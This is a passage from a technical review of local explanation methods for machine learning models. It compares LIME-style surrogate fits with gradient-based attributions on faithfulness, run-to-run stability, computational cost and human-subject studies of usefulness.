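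In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words preserve 79% of the model's original signal and beat 92% of random choices when the other words are deleted. When the other words are replaced instead, they preserve 39% of the signal and beat 68% of random choices.

The largest reversal involved a Llama-3.2 model on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another:

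| Explanation | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention seems slightly better than the gradient when tokens are deleted, but it is worse than chance and far behind the gradient when they are replaced. Such large changes were unusual. Switching from deletion to replacement moved attention's win rate across 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence, in 5 of 28 comparisons. The direction also varied. On long film reviews, replacing tokens instead of deleting them raised attention's win rate on the same model from 71.3% to 91.8%, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves a very unnatural text.

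With deletion, the gradient's win rate against random tokens was below 50% in 14 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 4 of 28 for attention. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

A deletion score with no random sets for comparison can look impressive simply because removing almost anything harms the output. In a separate test on written reasoning steps, one explanation for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a deletion score of 0.86, where 0.5 counted as good, but it beat random choices only 20% of the time. ICE did not include LIME, so it does not show whether LIME's rank against the gradient is equally sensitive.

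### A gradient for removal itself

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave each passage a fade level w. The model processes the passage normally at w = 0. At w = 1 the passage is masked out in every attention head, which has the same effect as deleting it while keeping the positions of the other tokens. The derivative with respect to w is one signed number per passage, however many tokens it contains, so there is no embedding gradient to reduce to a score. This is the text equivalent of the grouped gradient for image regions.

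This gradient can still be a poor guide to complete removal. Suppose a passage receives a share p of one attention head's attention. At fade level w, its share becomes

(1 − w)·p / (1 − w·p)

The derivative at w = 0 is −p(1 − p), so the gradient predicts that removal will lower the share by p(1 − p), but the share actually falls by p.

| Share of attention | Fall predicted by the gradient | Actual fall |
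|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A passage with 90% of the head's attention has the same gradient as one with 10%. This saturation occurs inside the network, so explaining the log-odds would not correct it. A fit can work well where a gradient fails in this way, because ContextCite needs the output to be close to linear only across contexts with passages fully present or fully absent, while the gradient estimate also needs it to be close to linear in between.

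Liaw and colleagues correct the gradient with higher derivatives. For passage i, the effect of removal on the output φ is

∂φ/∂wᵢ + (1/2)·∂²φ/∂wᵢ² + (1/6)·∂³φ/∂wᵢ³ + …

Backpropagation gives the first term exactly for every passage at once. Their algorithm estimates the later terms from derivatives along random directions. They proved that, with high probability, it estimates all the leave-one-out effects to within an error proportional to ε using a number of calls proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the prompt's length. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

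Each of these calls returns a gradient and higher derivatives, which takes more computation than a forward pass and requires access to the model's weights, so the calls are not comparable to ContextCite's. Improving the precision by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of calls by about 14.

The proof assumes that the terms of the series shrink quickly, a property Liaw and colleagues call stability. In the example with one attention head, each term is p times the previous one. With p = 0.9, the first four terms add up to only about a third of the true effect, so the assumption is doubtful for a passage that dominates the model's attention.

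Their experiment avoided this problem by testing the most important passage directly. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items and a question that only the seventh could answer. The gradient was largest for the seventh item, and removing that item lowered the log-probability of the answer the most. They then applied their algorithm to the other eleven items, where the estimated terms became smaller over the four orders they examined. The plain gradient therefore identified the right passage, but the test used only one easy prompt.

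None of the studies described here compares ContextCite with this gradient or with integrated gradients over the same fade levels, so they don't separate the benefit of fitting a linear model from the benefit of removing whole passages. Running all three methods on the same passages and log-odds could separate the two. If the log-odds were quadratic in the fade levels, the integrated gradients would equal the coefficients of an equally weighted linear fit, apart from sampling noise and the Lasso's shrinkage. A larger difference on a real model would come from more complex interactions between passages or from the model's response to half-faded text.

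## How repeatable and how costly each explanation is

The plain gradient of a fixed model at a fixed input is the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, because computing it involves no random choices. A sparse linear model fitted to random variations of the input gets slightly different weights in each run. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeat, but the weights still depend on one random sample among many possible ones. However, the gradient may change sharply between nearby inputs while a fit over a wide neighbourhood hardly changes. Papers use "stability" for both repeatability across runs and consistency across nearby inputs, although a method can have one without the other.

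### Nearby inputs

The gradient can change much more between nearby points than the surrogate's slope does. For the rippled function from an earlier section, x + 0.1·sin(50x), the gradient is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 0.063, while the slope of a Gaussian fit with width 0.1 is 1.00 at both points.

As shown earlier, the weights of a Gaussian fit change by at most M/s per unit of distance, where M is the length of the model's longest gradient and s is the Gaussian's width. Doubling the width therefore halves this limit. The plain gradient has no such limit.

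Agarwal and colleagues tested the stability of the Gaussian fit and the averaged gradient on their three small networks. For each test instance, they created ten neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, explained all eleven inputs with a width of 1, and recorded the largest difference between the instance's explanation and a neighbour's. The average of these differences fell towards zero as the number of variations grew. For the averaged gradient, it levelled off after about 200 variations, sooner and at a lower value than for the Gaussian fit.

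Since the differences shrank with more variations, much of what the test first measured was sampling noise, not the effect of moving to a neighbour. The test also left out the plain gradient, so it does not show that averaging helped. The plain gradients may have been just as steady, because these small networks had smooth activation functions. A result on the bankruptcy data suggests this, since narrower noise made the explanations steady with fewer variations, even though the theoretical limit is weaker for narrow noise.

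LIME with binned features differs from both because its weights change only when a feature crosses a bin edge, and then they can jump. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these jumps could explain why other researchers found LIME unstable between similar inputs. Crossings aren't necessarily rare. Suppose a table has ten independent features with four bins each, and a small change moves every feature up by one percentile. Each feature then has a 3% chance of crossing an edge, so there is a 26% chance that at least one does.

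If the model responds differently at two neighbouring inputs, a good local explanation should differ too, so a steadier explanation is not always better. A steady explanation can also be misleading, because people can deliberately manipulate both kinds of explanation.

### Why LIME's weights vary between runs

Tan and colleagues traced much of LIME's run-to-run variation on images to its closeness weights. They measured the distance between the original and a variation as the Euclidean distance between their on/off lists. With a width of 0.25, a variation that lacks k regions then has a weight of exp(−16k). For a picture with 20 regions:

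- One missing region gives a weight of about 0.0000001.
- Ten missing regions, the typical number, give a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.
- The chance that a random variation lacks at most one region is about 0.00002, so a set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none.

The ridge penalty therefore dominates the fit, as it did in the earlier example with a width of 0.05. The order of the shrunken coefficients depends on the few variations that happened to be least altered in that run.

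The effect was measured by explaining 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each and comparing the lists of the top 20 regions. At this width, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 variations. Two random lists of 20 would score about 0.33 for a picture with 40 regions and 0.20 for one with 60, so the repeated lists overlapped little more than chance.

This problem arises for images when someone switches from the package's default cosine distance to Euclidean distance without also widening the neighbourhood. It does not arise with the default settings, because cosine distance gives much larger weights at the same width.

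Tan and colleagues' repair, GLIME, builds the closeness weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial keeps each region with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the width, and counts all variations equally. Without a penalty, its weights approach LIME's as the number of variations grows. GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of removing regions. The table gives their Jaccard indices for the top 20 regions.

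| Width | Chance that a region stays | Binomial, 128 variations | Binomial, 1,024 variations | Gauss, 1,024 variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect figures in the first row are suspect. If the sampling followed the formula, there would be less than a 1% chance that any of the 1,024 variations of a 60-region picture had a region missing. A fit on 1,024 identical pictures would be highly repeatable but would contain no information about the regions. At a width of 0.5, where each variation is missing about one region, the index is much lower. The Gaussian version's figures are more convincing because they barely depend on the width.

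For very narrow on/off neighbourhoods, it is simpler to remove each region once, which gives the leave-one-out limit directly and without random variation. This takes 61 queries for 60 regions.

Tan and colleagues also argue that GLIME-Binomial needs exponentially fewer variations than LIME. They prove that a certain number of variations is enough for each method, and LIME's number contains an extra factor of 2^(8d), where d is the number of regions. But either number may be far more than necessary, so comparing them does not prove that LIME needs exponentially more. Even GLIME's number contains the factor exp(4/σ²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ when the width σ is 0.25.

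### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In recent measurements, agreement between repeated runs ranges from near-perfect to very low, depending mostly on how many features the fit has to rank. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained 120 predictions of a random forest that used 12 features to estimate whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME ran without bins on 5,000 variations. The median rank correlation between two LIME runs, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.944, and the top three features typically did not change. Kernel SHAP reached 0.997 but used 60,000 model evaluations, 12 times as many as LIME, because it averaged each of its 1,500 variations over 40 background rows.

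Patel then tried six ways of replacing each person's age with one of a few representative ages before it reached the forest, and compared the resulting change in LIME's weight for age with the variation between repeat runs. The change was larger than that variation in only two of the six cases, so someone comparing two single runs could easily have mistaken noise for an effect. The earlier comparison of three lung-cancer networks did not include this check.

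For images, repeatability depends heavily on how the software divides the picture. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) explains the predictions of a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. It compares ordinary superpixels with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around text. The insertion score in the table measures how well the class score recovers as the most important regions are added back to a blank page.

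| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 |

Telnoff and colleagues used no penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the low figures here. Finer grids have more weights to estimate and more regions of nearly equal importance, so a little noise can change how the regions rank. Repeatability alone is a poor guide to which regions to use, because the plain grid was the most repeatable choice but the text boxes had the better insertion score.

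Lindl and colleagues found much better agreement on ordinary photographs. They explained each of 100 photographs ten times and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten most important regions. LIME scored 0.889. Two versions that fill the missing regions with a plausible background scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic variations did not make the explanations more repeatable.

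Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, asked how far down a ranking a reader can trust the order. They ran each method 50 times on 50 instances from each of four tabular datasets, then counted how many of the top features had clearly separate distributions of scores. For a random forest, SHAP separated at least as many features as LIME on every instance in two datasets, and on 96% and 74% of instances in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. A method that uses only on/off variations can do this on a small table by trying every combination, since ten features have only 1,024.

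Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, added slight noise to instances from six tabular datasets and checked whether the top five features stayed the same for 18 neural networks. Their method, ABLE, fits a linear classifier to pairs of points on either side of a nearby decision boundary. The average Jaccard index between the original and new top-five sets was 0.878 for LIME, 0.903 for GLIME and between 0.901 and 0.932 for four versions of ABLE. These figures also reflect run-to-run noise, because each method drew new variations for the altered input.

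Both methods failed severely on a network trained on the Covertype dataset, where LIME scored 0.311 and GLIME 0.273, much worse than their averages. LIME's R-squared was only 0.026, so its linear surrogates described almost none of the network's behaviour and their largest weights meant little. But a better fit does not always make explanations more repeatable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that linear surrogates were highly repeatable but too simple, while more flexible ones could fit better and vary more between runs.

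### What each explanation costs

A plain gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass to the input, which each take roughly the same amount of computation. Computing the gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two queries, or three if the software also computes derivatives for the network's weights. The table lists typical numbers of passes.

| Explanation | Forward passes | Backward passes | Same in every run? |
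|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or grouped gradient | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | About 20 | About 20 | Yes |
| Averaged gradient | 50 to 200 | 50 to 200 | No |
| Removing each of d features once | d + 1 | 0 | Yes |
| LIME on images, default | 1,000 | 0 | No |
| LIME on text or tables, default | 5,000 | 0 | No |

Default image LIME takes several hundred times as much computation as a gradient. Explaining a language model can take far fewer queries; ContextCite used 32. The difference in waiting time is smaller than the difference in computation, because a computer can process many variations at once. A backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass, because the software has to keep the network's intermediate results.

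For a small model, the time an explanation takes hardly matters. Khadka and colleagues measured between 0.11 and 0.21 seconds per LIME explanation on their tabular networks. They describe the fastest version of ABLE as needing 300 queries instead of 5,000, but it took slightly longer than LIME. The 300 queries cover only the points used in the final fit, and finding those points takes further computation.

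### Why a query reveals less than a gradient

A plane in d features has d + 1 unknowns, which are its d weights and a constant. Each query returns one output, which gives one equation. With fewer than d + 1 queries, infinitely many planes match all the outputs. If the model is exactly linear, d + 1 queries are enough, one at the instance and one for each feature, with only that feature changed.

For a picture with 150,000 pixel values, fitting a linear surrogate takes 150,001 queries, whereas one backward pass gives all 150,000 derivatives. Grouping the pixels into 60 regions reduces the number of queries to 61. Sparsity can reduce it further, as it did for ContextCite.

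The guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues prove reflect this difference. Let ε be the acceptable error in the whole list of weights, δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and C a constant that can differ between the two results. For the averaged gradient, it is enough to have

n ≥ C · (M/ε)² · ln(d/δ)

For the Gaussian fit, on a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the corresponding condition is

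n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(εs², εs³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/s²)²

where ‖x‖ is the length of the instance's feature vector. The fit's formula has an extra factor of d, as one would expect when each query returns one number and each gradient returns d. If εs² is the smallest term in the brackets, halving the width multiplies the required number by 16. The fit's formula does not contain M, however, so a very steep model can favour the fit, as the steep logistic curve did earlier.

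These formulas are poor guides to how many variations to use. The fit's guarantee depends on ‖x‖. Shifting the zero point of the features changes ‖x‖ but not the slopes of a plane with a constant term, so this dependence must come from the method of proof. Garreau and von Luxburg's corresponding guarantee for binned LIME is looser still. For ten features, outputs between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires more than 10²⁰ variations. But in their experiments, the package's default of 5,000 gave weights that matched the predicted ones well.

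Quadrupling the number of variations halves the random error in the weights. A user can estimate this error by running the fit several times with different seeds and measuring the spread of the weights.

### When a narrow neighbourhood fails

In theory, a narrow Gaussian fit recovers the gradient of a smooth model from queries alone, but it needs exact outputs. Suppose a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and the true slope is 0.05 per unit. With a width of 0.01, the probability typically changes by only 0.0005, so at most instances every variation returns the same number and the fitted slope is zero. If the instance lies exactly where the rounding changes, the fitted slope is about 0.40, eight times too large. With a width of 1, the outputs spread over many rounding steps and the errors mostly cancel out.

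Random outputs cause a similar problem, for example when a language model samples its answers. Randomness with standard deviation τ in each output adds an error of about τ/(s√n) to each weight. Halving the width s doubles this error, and compensating for that requires four times as many variations. The table assumes τ = 0.02, 1,000 variations and a function of one feature whose third derivative is 1.

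| Width | Difference between the expected fit and the gradient | Error from random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.06 |

A width of about 0.1 would be best here for estimating the gradient. At 0.01, the random error would be much larger than a true slope of 0.05. Someone with access to the network can avoid the rounding by differentiating the score before the service rounds it, and can often avoid the randomness by differentiating the probability of an answer instead of sampling answers.

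## Studies of what people learn from each explanation

LIME's explanations are short so that people can understand them. To test whether explanations help, researchers have given people explanations and a task, such as choosing the better of two models or guessing what a model will predict. Few of these studies included both a fitted surrogate and a gradient. In the most direct comparison, people did about as well with words chosen by a plain gradient as with words chosen by LIME.

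### The three studies in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues first asked crowd workers which of two classifiers would do better in the real world at sorting texts into Christianity and atheism. Both had learned from old newsgroup posts. One relied on names and header words that don't indicate the topic outside that collection, while the researchers had removed many such words from the other's training data. The first classifier did better on held-out posts, at 94.0% against 88.6%, but worse on web pages about religion, at 57.3% against 69.0%. Workers saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per classifier.

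Each condition had 100 workers, who were good at this whichever explanation they saw. They did better with LIME than with a greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. They also did better when an algorithm picked documents that together covered many important words than when the documents were chosen at random.

In the second study, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked. They then showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people and repeated this step once more, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers knew nothing about machine learning and never saw those pages.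 A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

In the third and best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it was using. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

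| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after the researchers had asked how the classifier worked. That probably doesn't account for all of the increase, but we can't tell from the study how much of it came from LIME.

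*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a better controlled study, in which 1,150 people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some people saw explanations while learning, some saw none, and some saw maps that carried no information about the classifier. The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the decisions than no maps at all.

None of the three LIME studies showed participants a gradient. In a simulated version of the first study, the Parzen gradient did only slightly better than chance, and Ribeiro and colleagues used the greedy method as the baseline in the study with human participants. But all the classifiers in these studies were differentiable, so exact gradients could have been computed. The grouped gradient might also have highlighted the snow.

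### The same number of words, chosen two ways

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared LIME with the plain gradient, which the LIME paper did not do. Crowd workers read a document with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed how a small neural network had classified it, knowing that the network could be wrong. Some workers saw words selected by LIME and others saw words selected by the gradient, in the same layout. The gradient method was the simplest form of the truncated gradient described earlier, because the network had one input per word and so one derivative per word.

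The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. The columns for wrong predictions combine the results for both kinds of error and both list lengths.

| How the words were chosen | Movie reviews, all | Movie reviews, network wrong | Newsgroup posts, all | Newsgroup posts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52 | 45 | 62 | 52 |
| LIME, 500 variations | 80 | 76 | 74 | 75 |
| LIME, 5,000 variations | 85 | 80 | 76 | 68 |
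| Deleting each word in turn | 87 | 80 | 74 | 72 |
| Plain gradient | 85 | 79 | 79 | 77 |

The network's mistakes are the most revealing cases, because workers can't get them right just by understanding the text. On mistakes in movie reviews, LIME with 5,000 variations and the gradient again did equally well. On mistakes in newsgroup posts, the gradient did eight points better, but there were only 44 such documents. LIME also did better on these documents with 500 variations than with 5,000, which suggests that chance played a large part.

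A tie would mean little if workers had ignored the highlighting, so Nguyen replaced some of the gradient's top ten words in movie reviews with random ones. Correct guesses fell from 86% to 80% with two words replaced and to 65% with eight replaced, so the test could detect a moderately worse list. The two methods also had similar results in a deletion test on the same network. Changing the prediction for a movie review required removing 6.4% of its words in the gradient's order and 6.6% in LIME's.

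This is good evidence that the gradient can replace the fitted linear model for a small network on tasks where single words indicate the answer. It is weaker evidence that this holds for large language models, whose gradients are harder to turn into word scores.

### Predicting a model once the explanation is gone

Nguyen's workers could see the explanation while they guessed. A harder test is whether people learn something they can use on new inputs without an explanation.

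Hase and Bansal (2020) ran such a test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, with 32 undergraduates. They tested LIME and four other methods, but no gradient. The students studied 16 of a neural network's predictions and guessed its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 predictions with explanations and guessed again. In a second test, the students saw a prediction with its explanation and guessed how the network would respond to an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that students could not do well just by giving the true answer.

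Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from about 71%, on a table of personal data used to predict income. On excerpts from movie reviews, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, from about 63%. The 95% confidence intervals extend about nine points either side of each estimate, so LIME may have usefully raised accuracy on the reviews or lowered it.

LIME's gain on the income data was the only clear result among ten combinations of method and data, with a p-value of 0.014. If no method had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong in ten independent tests would be about 13%. Practice could also have raised accuracy, and nobody repeated the task without explanations, so the study couldn't measure that effect separately. But the other four methods raised accuracy on the income data by at most 5.3 points, so practice alone is unlikely to explain LIME's gain.

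Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) included a gradient method in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They recruited 173 crowd workers, about 25 per condition, and used classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People find this task hard, so they have few expectations of their own to rely on. Workers guessed how a classifier would label each review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience described. They practised on 20 reviews with highlighted words and were tested on 10 without highlights.

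The table gives the results for BERT, a neural language model. The last column comes from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. Workers in that condition saw the linear model's weights as highlights, along with a list of its 20 strongest words for each class.

| | No explanation | LIME | Integrated gradients | Linear imitation of the whole model |
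|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts guessed correctly | 57.1% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 55.7% |
| Verdicts reversed by editing, with highlights | 15.0% | 14.4% | 23.6% | 40.6% |
| Verdicts reversed by editing, without highlights | 12.4% | 7.7% | 13.6% | 31.6% |

(The workers without an explanation never saw highlights, so their two editing figures come from the practice and test reviews.)

Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped people guess the verdict. While the highlights were visible, integrated gradients improved editing by an estimated 8.8 points over no explanation (95% interval 0.6 to 16.9), but the benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed. LIME's estimated effect on editing with the highlights visible was −0.5 points (95% interval −8.6 to 7.6).

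Workers did use LIME's explanations. When their first edit was to substitute a word, they chose a word from LIME's top fifth 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. But Arora and colleagues found that BERT's confidence fell more when workers edited the words highlighted by integrated gradients than when they edited LIME's. A gradient method was therefore more helpful than LIME for this task, though the study did not test a gradient taken at a single point.

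The linear model that imitated BERT helped far more than either, even after the highlights were removed. A linear surrogate can therefore teach people something about a neural network. This one helped with new reviews because it approximated BERT over thousands of reviews, whereas LIME's weights describe BERT's behaviour only around a single review. In that sense, asking people to predict a model's output on new inputs is an unfair test of a local explanation, which is not meant to describe the model far from the instance.

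### Separating the format from the content

The form of an explanation can change people's answers as much as the method that produced it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed this in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, using 488 participants and convolutional networks that classified Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. In one task, people saw only the three strongest words or phrases from a text and guessed the predicted class. A confident answer scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong.

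Their gradient method multiplied the activation of each phrase detector inside the network by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, much like gradient times input. They also tested relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the words.

| Explanation | Amazon reviews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.69 | 0.70 |
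| Gradient method, phrases | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.29 |

LIME's lead over the gradient method was statistically significant only on the abstracts, where it was 0.17. Showing phrases instead of words raised relevance propagation's score on the abstracts by slightly more, 0.18. Phrases helped the other methods, so the single-word format is unlikely to explain LIME's lead.

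Both methods did less well in another of their tasks, in which people compared explanations from two networks and chose the more reasonable one. On Amazon reviews, neither LIME nor the gradient method did significantly better than random highlighting. This may differ from the 2016 result because the models were different. The bad newsgroup classifier relied on words that obviously had nothing to do with religion, while the worse network here had merely stopped training too early.

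On images, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, asked 60 people without experience in explainable AI to choose the most accurate of three classifiers that made identical predictions on the images shown. Each person saw explanations from one method. Two methods were integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to draw a smooth, coarse heat map. Before any further help, the percentages of correct choices were:

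- Grad-CAM: 79%
- SHAP: 47%
- LIME: 36%
- Integrated gradients: 21%

Guessing would give 33%. The best and worst results both came from gradient methods, so whether a method uses gradients or fits a surrogate model can't explain the ranking. Integrated gradients score separate pixels, and people may find the scattered dots harder to read than Grad-CAM's patches. However, Zhang and colleagues picked images for which the more accurate model's explanation looked more reasonable, because they wanted to test whether people understood the explanations. The percentages therefore don't rank the methods on ordinary images. There were also only 15 people per method.

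A cleaner test would show people the grouped gradient in LIME's format, with the same number of regions, so that any remaining difference would come from the scores. Nguyen's study did this for words, but none of the image studies described here did it for regions.

### Ratings, and language models in place of people

Zhang and colleagues' study includes both kinds of explanation, which is unusual in recent work. Many other studies only ask people for their opinion of one kind. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated plain-gradient maps from three versions of an image classifier. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), non-experts rated LIME's short list of weights slightly closer to "confusing" than to "clear", at −0.30 on a scale centred on zero, and rated a language model's version at 1.05.

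People's ratings of an explanation are weak evidence that it is useful. Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME the highest average rating on both kinds of data, although it clearly helped with only one. Their ratings of individual explanations also did not predict whether they would guess correctly. The same caution applies to Tan and colleagues' results, in which participants rated GLIME above LIME (3.42 against 2.33 on images the model had misclassified).

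Success at a task is better evidence, but it still measures how useful an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model. One of Nguyen's examples was an e-mail from the atheism newsgroup that the network confidently assigned to Christianity. The highlighted words, including "thanks", "question" and "seminary", did drive the prediction, since deleting a few words changed it. Workers still guessed atheism, because most of the words meant nothing to them. When a model is right, an unfaithful explanation that highlights sensible words can still lead people to the correct guess.

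Some researchers now replace the human participants with programs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model to predict another model's answers from verbal explanations. Whole sentences improved its predictions more than smaller pieces of text did, while rewriting the top-ranked evidence in fluent prose added very little. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a program can work out the answer without using the explanation.

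A program can also extract more from an explanation than a person would. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to do Hase and Bansal's income task. After 16 examples, it scored 94.2% with LIME and 82.3% without an explanation, compared with 81.9% and 70.7% for people. Unlike the students in Hase and Bansal's first test, the program received an explanation of the same input for which it had to predict the model's output. LIME's weights and constant add up to an estimate of that output, so the program may have learned to get the answer from their sum.
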